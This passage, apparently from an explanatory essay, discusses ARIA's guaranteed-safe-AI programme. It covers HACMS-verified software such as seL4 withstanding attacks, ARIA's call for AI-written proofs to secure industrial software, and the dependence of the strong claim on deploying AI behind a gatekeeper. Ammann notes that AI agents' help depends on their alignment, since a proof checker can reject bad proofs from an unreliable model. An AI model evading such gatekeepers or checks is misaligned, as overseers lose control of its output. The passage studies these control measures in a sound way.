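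There is good evidence that the narrower aim is achievable. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA (2026) argues in its call for cybersecurity projects that verified software would leave attackers fewer openings and let defenders concentrate on those that remain. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents the call as a test of whether proofs written with AI can secure industrial software at a useful scale and speed.

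ARIA's change of plan shows how much the strong claim for guaranteed safe AI depends on developers agreeing to deploy their systems behind a gatekeeper. It doesn't refute the approach, since nobody built the full gatekeeper and found that it failed. Ammann also lists the reliability of the models as an open question. The programme assumes that AI agents can help with formal methods without being blindly trusted, but she writes that the amount of help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". A checker can reject a bad proof from an unreliable model, but it can't make the model produce a good one. Ammann expects that trust will be needed mainly in the specifications and assumptions, which AI agents will help people write.
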